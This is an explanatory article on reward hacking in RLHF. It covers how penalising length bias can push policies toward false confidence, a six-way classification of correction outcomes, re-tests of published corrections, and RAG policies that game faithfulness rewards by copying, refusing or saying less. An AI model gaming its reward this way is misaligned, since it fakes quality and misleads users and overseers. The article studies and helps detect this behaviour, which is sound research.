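TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model answers in its own words. The third row gives the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

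The rise in confidence fits an earlier finding by Fein and colleagues that reward models give lower scores to answers that open with a hedge. Under a length penalty, dropping the hedge both reduces the penalty, because the answer is shorter, and raises the reward model's score.

It is less clear that the policy lost accuracy *because* it expressed more confidence. Stated confidence rose by 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may simply have left the model less room to recall and check facts, which would lower accuracy on free-form questions but not on multiple-choice ones. In that case, the length penalty reduced accuracy directly, and the extra confidence was a second side effect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating the run with a reward that penalizes length and gives no bonus for confidence.

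Sycophancy didn't change by a statistically significant amount, despite the correlation in the Reddit answers. Correcting for one of two correlated features may not noticeably change the other, so developers have to measure the effect in training.

### Six possible results of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the optimal policy trained on the original reward with the one trained on the corrected reward. They look at how true reward changed and whether the average value of any spurious feature changed, other than the one the correction targeted. A feature is spurious if, once the other features are fixed, it carries no information about true reward.

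| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The GRPO experiment counts as harmful substitution. In the three-answer example, penalties of 0.5 and 1 lead to contaminated success, and a penalty of 2 leads to harmful substitution.

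Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature is part of quality, as length can be in a proof. Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If every fraction makes the policy worse, the developer should probably leave the feature uncorrected.

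The classification misses some substitution because features such as length are usually informative as well as biased. The definition treats an informative feature as relevant to quality, so a policy that shifts towards one doesn't count as exploiting something new.

### Why a fixed test set can't tell these results apart

Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer correlate with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. But the policy trained with that reward model will write different answers, and how they differ depends on the policy's starting point.

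In the three-answer example, the effect of the penalty depends on the starting policy, even when the reward model and the penalty of 2 stay the same. If the starting policy never gives the blunt answer and gives the careful one 90% of the time, the penalty raises the careful share from 55% to 100%. If it gives the blunt answer 10% of the time, as before, the penalty lowers the careful share from 50% to 18%. A test that scores the three answers gives identical results in both cases.

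Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version. Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds all three with equal weight. The correction removes length. The features are uncorrelated in the test answers, but four starting policies correlate them differently.

| Length with confidence | Length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result |
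|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | 0 | +1/(2β) | Success |
| ½ | −½ | −1/(2β) | +1/(2β) | Contaminated success |
| ½ | Slightly above 0 | −1/(2β) | Slightly below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | ½ | 0 | −1/(2β) | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same in every row, so any test score would also be the same in every row, even if the researchers knew the true reward of each test answer. More test questions or better labels therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

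In the two middle rows, confidence falls towards the starting policy's level, so the policy exploits confidence less than before. Oddly, this still counts as contamination or substitution, because the definitions include changes in either direction. The proof works equally well with a correlation of −½ between length and confidence, which would make confidence rise. But a developer who reads that a correction led to "substitution" should check which way the other feature moved.

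The proof also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and researchers know β, they can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to estimate what the optimal policy will do, much as Monteiro Paes and colleagues' covariance formula does. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but add that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes. Heavy optimization tends to lead to such answers.

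Tests of ranking also don't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so a correction can strengthen or weaken optimization without changing ranking accuracy. Apparent substitution may therefore be partly a change in how strongly the policy is optimized.

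A second theorem shows that researchers can always identify which of the six classes a result belongs to if they measure true reward and every spurious feature on both optimized policies. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the classes, but it is useful in practice as a list of what to measure. True reward is the hardest to measure, so researchers need a stand-in for it, such as factual accuracy.

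Real measurements are also noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds the margin of error. They don't adjust for the number of features checked, because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution. With ten independent features and a 95% margin, a correction with no side effects would still appear to have at least one about 40% of the time.

Evidence from other groups supports the warning about fixed test sets. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy after PPO.

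### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-n to select answers. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the part of a score that length predicts, and the linear probe removes a length direction from the reward model's hidden state.

On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration lowered the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. This is the usual measure, but it pools answers to different prompts, a weakness that Fein and colleagues had already pointed out. When answers to the same prompt were compared, the four recent reward models all ended up favoring shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before calibration. On school maths problems, all five models ended up favoring longer answers, and in the four recent ones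 the correlation was stronger than before calibration.

Correcting for length can introduce a bias toward shorter answers. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to both a 100-word and a 200-word answer to an easy question, and a score of 4 to both a 400-word and a 500-word answer to a hard question. The model has no length bias within either question. But across all four answers, the best-fitting line rises by 0.9 points per 100 words, because the hard question has longer answers and higher scores. After a developer subtracts that line, the shorter answer to each question leads by 0.9 points.

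The effect on selected answers varied. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the losses exceeded the margin of error. The linear probe did better, with gains on four of the five reward models.

These re-tests show that corrections can fail while appearing to succeed, but they don't show that exploitation moved to another feature. The researchers didn't measure confidence or other features in the selected answers, so each loss could be due to overcorrection instead. The within-prompt results suggest overcorrection, at least on AlpacaEval, where a mild preference for length often became a stronger preference for brevity.

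A correction may also depend on the answers used to calibrate it. In a simulation with a curved length bias, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average length of the calibration answers. With one set, the correction subtracted a length bonus and made the policy worse, but with a set of much shorter answers it added a length bonus and improved the policy. Fein and colleagues had a related problem when they needed to build a new probe for AlpacaEval prompts.

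### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on removing biases from reward models or from DPO. For five of the methods, true reward fell in at least one setting, and for two of those five the evidence comes from the re-tests. Another 12 papers evaluated either trained policies or selected answers and reported an improvement, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other features. The remaining 13 didn't measure true reward after optimization.

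None of the 30 therefore provides enough evidence to establish that removing one bias did not move the exploitation elsewhere. None measured the confidence expressed in the optimized policy's outputs, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect it.

This finding shows that measurements are missing, not that the 30 methods failed. The twelve with reported gains may well have removed one bias without introducing another. But their stand-ins for true reward, often a model judge, could share the policy's new bias. If a judge scores confident answers higher, a policy that replaces padding with false confidence will appear to have improved. Some researchers have measured more than one feature in trained policies. The experiments with BiasReducer, for example, compared length, sycophancy and rated quality before and after the correction, and all three either improved or stayed about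 the same.

### Copying, refusing and saying less

Some of the clearest examples of one exploit replacing another come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents found by a search. Developers want answers to be faithful to the documents, but a policy can raise its faithfulness score by copying passages word for word.

In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained such models on simple word-based measures of the qualities that model judges look for. The experiment crossed two treatments, a penalty for bad formatting and a step called cleaning, with six matched random seeds. With cleaning alone, the copy rate was 0.27. The format penalty, a common safeguard against gaming the reward, made the policy copy almost everything, at a rate of 0.99.

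On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, the trained policies averaged 21% accuracy, counting only answers they stated themselves, compared with 51% for the original model. Policies that copied more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.74 across twelve retrained policies. A judge that checks only whether the documents support an answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

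But Nagori also found that some exploits do little harm. Copying a passage only added clutter when the policy stated its answer first, but it lowered accuracy when the copied text replaced the answer. A new exploit can therefore do more or less harm than the one it replaces, and counting exploits doesn't show which.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that suppressing one exploit led the policy to others. Training Qwen3.5-9B on a faithfulness reward raised the share of copied text from 38.8% to 72.8% and cut the average answer from 74 words to 14. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and emptier. With a penalty on copying, the policy declined to answer most questions. All these rewards rose during training, but neither of the two model judges preferred any of the resulting policies to the original model.

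The same paper tested a reward that guards against several shortcuts at once by giving credit for supported sentences that the model writes itself. The judges rated the resulting policy above all the others but only about as good as the original model, so covering more shortcuts prevented the damage but produced no real gain.

Both studies used automatic measures of overlap or support as rewards, not reward models trained on preference pairs. A word-based measure is much easier to satisfy with empty answers than a good reward model. The results show that a policy can move from one exploit to another, but they probably overstate how readily this happens with human preferences.

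### When a correction is still worth making

A correction can be useful even if it has side effects. In the three-answer example, the penalty of 0.5 made blunt answers four times as common but raised the average true reward by 0.3. A developer who rejected every contaminated success would have kept a policy that padded 46% of its answers. Whether to accept a correction depends on how much harm the second bias does. A developer might reasonably accept a more formal tone in exchange for less padding, but not false confidence in medical answers.

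Developers can also correct the second bias once they have found it. Applying the 0.5 penalty and removing the confidence bonus together raise the careful share to 98%. On this view, substitution is a reason to keep correcting. Lamparth and colleagues regard repeated correction as unavoidable for qualities that no program can check, but warn that each round can introduce the bias that the next must remove.

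Whether those rounds converge is an open question. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method designed for repeated correction. A judge checks each answer against a short list of penalties, which can grow over time but can only cover exploits that someone has already noticed. The method rejects any new penalty that overlaps with an old one, so that the policy isn't penalized more than once for the same behavior.

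If developers notice the largest biases first, each remaining bias would do less damage. But a small bias can become important if the policy optimizes harder, and a rare one may not appear until an earlier correction makes it worth exploiting. The blunt answer made up only 4% of the uncorrected policy's output, so a developer looking for the next problem could easily have missed it.

### How to test a correction

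The main training experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one kind of correction, a fixed penalty per token. Most of the methods in the survey are more selective, and some, such as RRM, penalize a feature only when it is preferred regardless of the prompt. Nobody has shown how often such methods lead to harmful substitution in large models.

Measurements on the optimized policy give a guarantee only for the features that researchers choose to track, so the policy may still have shifted to exploiting one that nobody measured. The guarantee also relies on averages, so a policy that became more confident when wrong and less confident when right could have the same average confidence as before.

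With those limits in mind, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims to have removed a bias should

- optimize a policy against both the original and the corrected reward, by best-of-n or a short reinforcement learning run, and compare the true reward of the results
- measure at least length, stated confidence and sycophancy in both policies, whichever bias the correction targets
- report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores
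- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and estimate the correction from differences between answers to the same prompt.

Best-of-n is the easiest way to follow this advice, but it optimizes only mildly. In the three-answer example, with a penalty of 2, the blunt answer scores highest. Best-of-2 would select it only 19% of the time, and best-of-16 would select it 81% of the time. A test should therefore optimize at least as hard as the developer plans to in training, and measure the other features at several points during the optimization.
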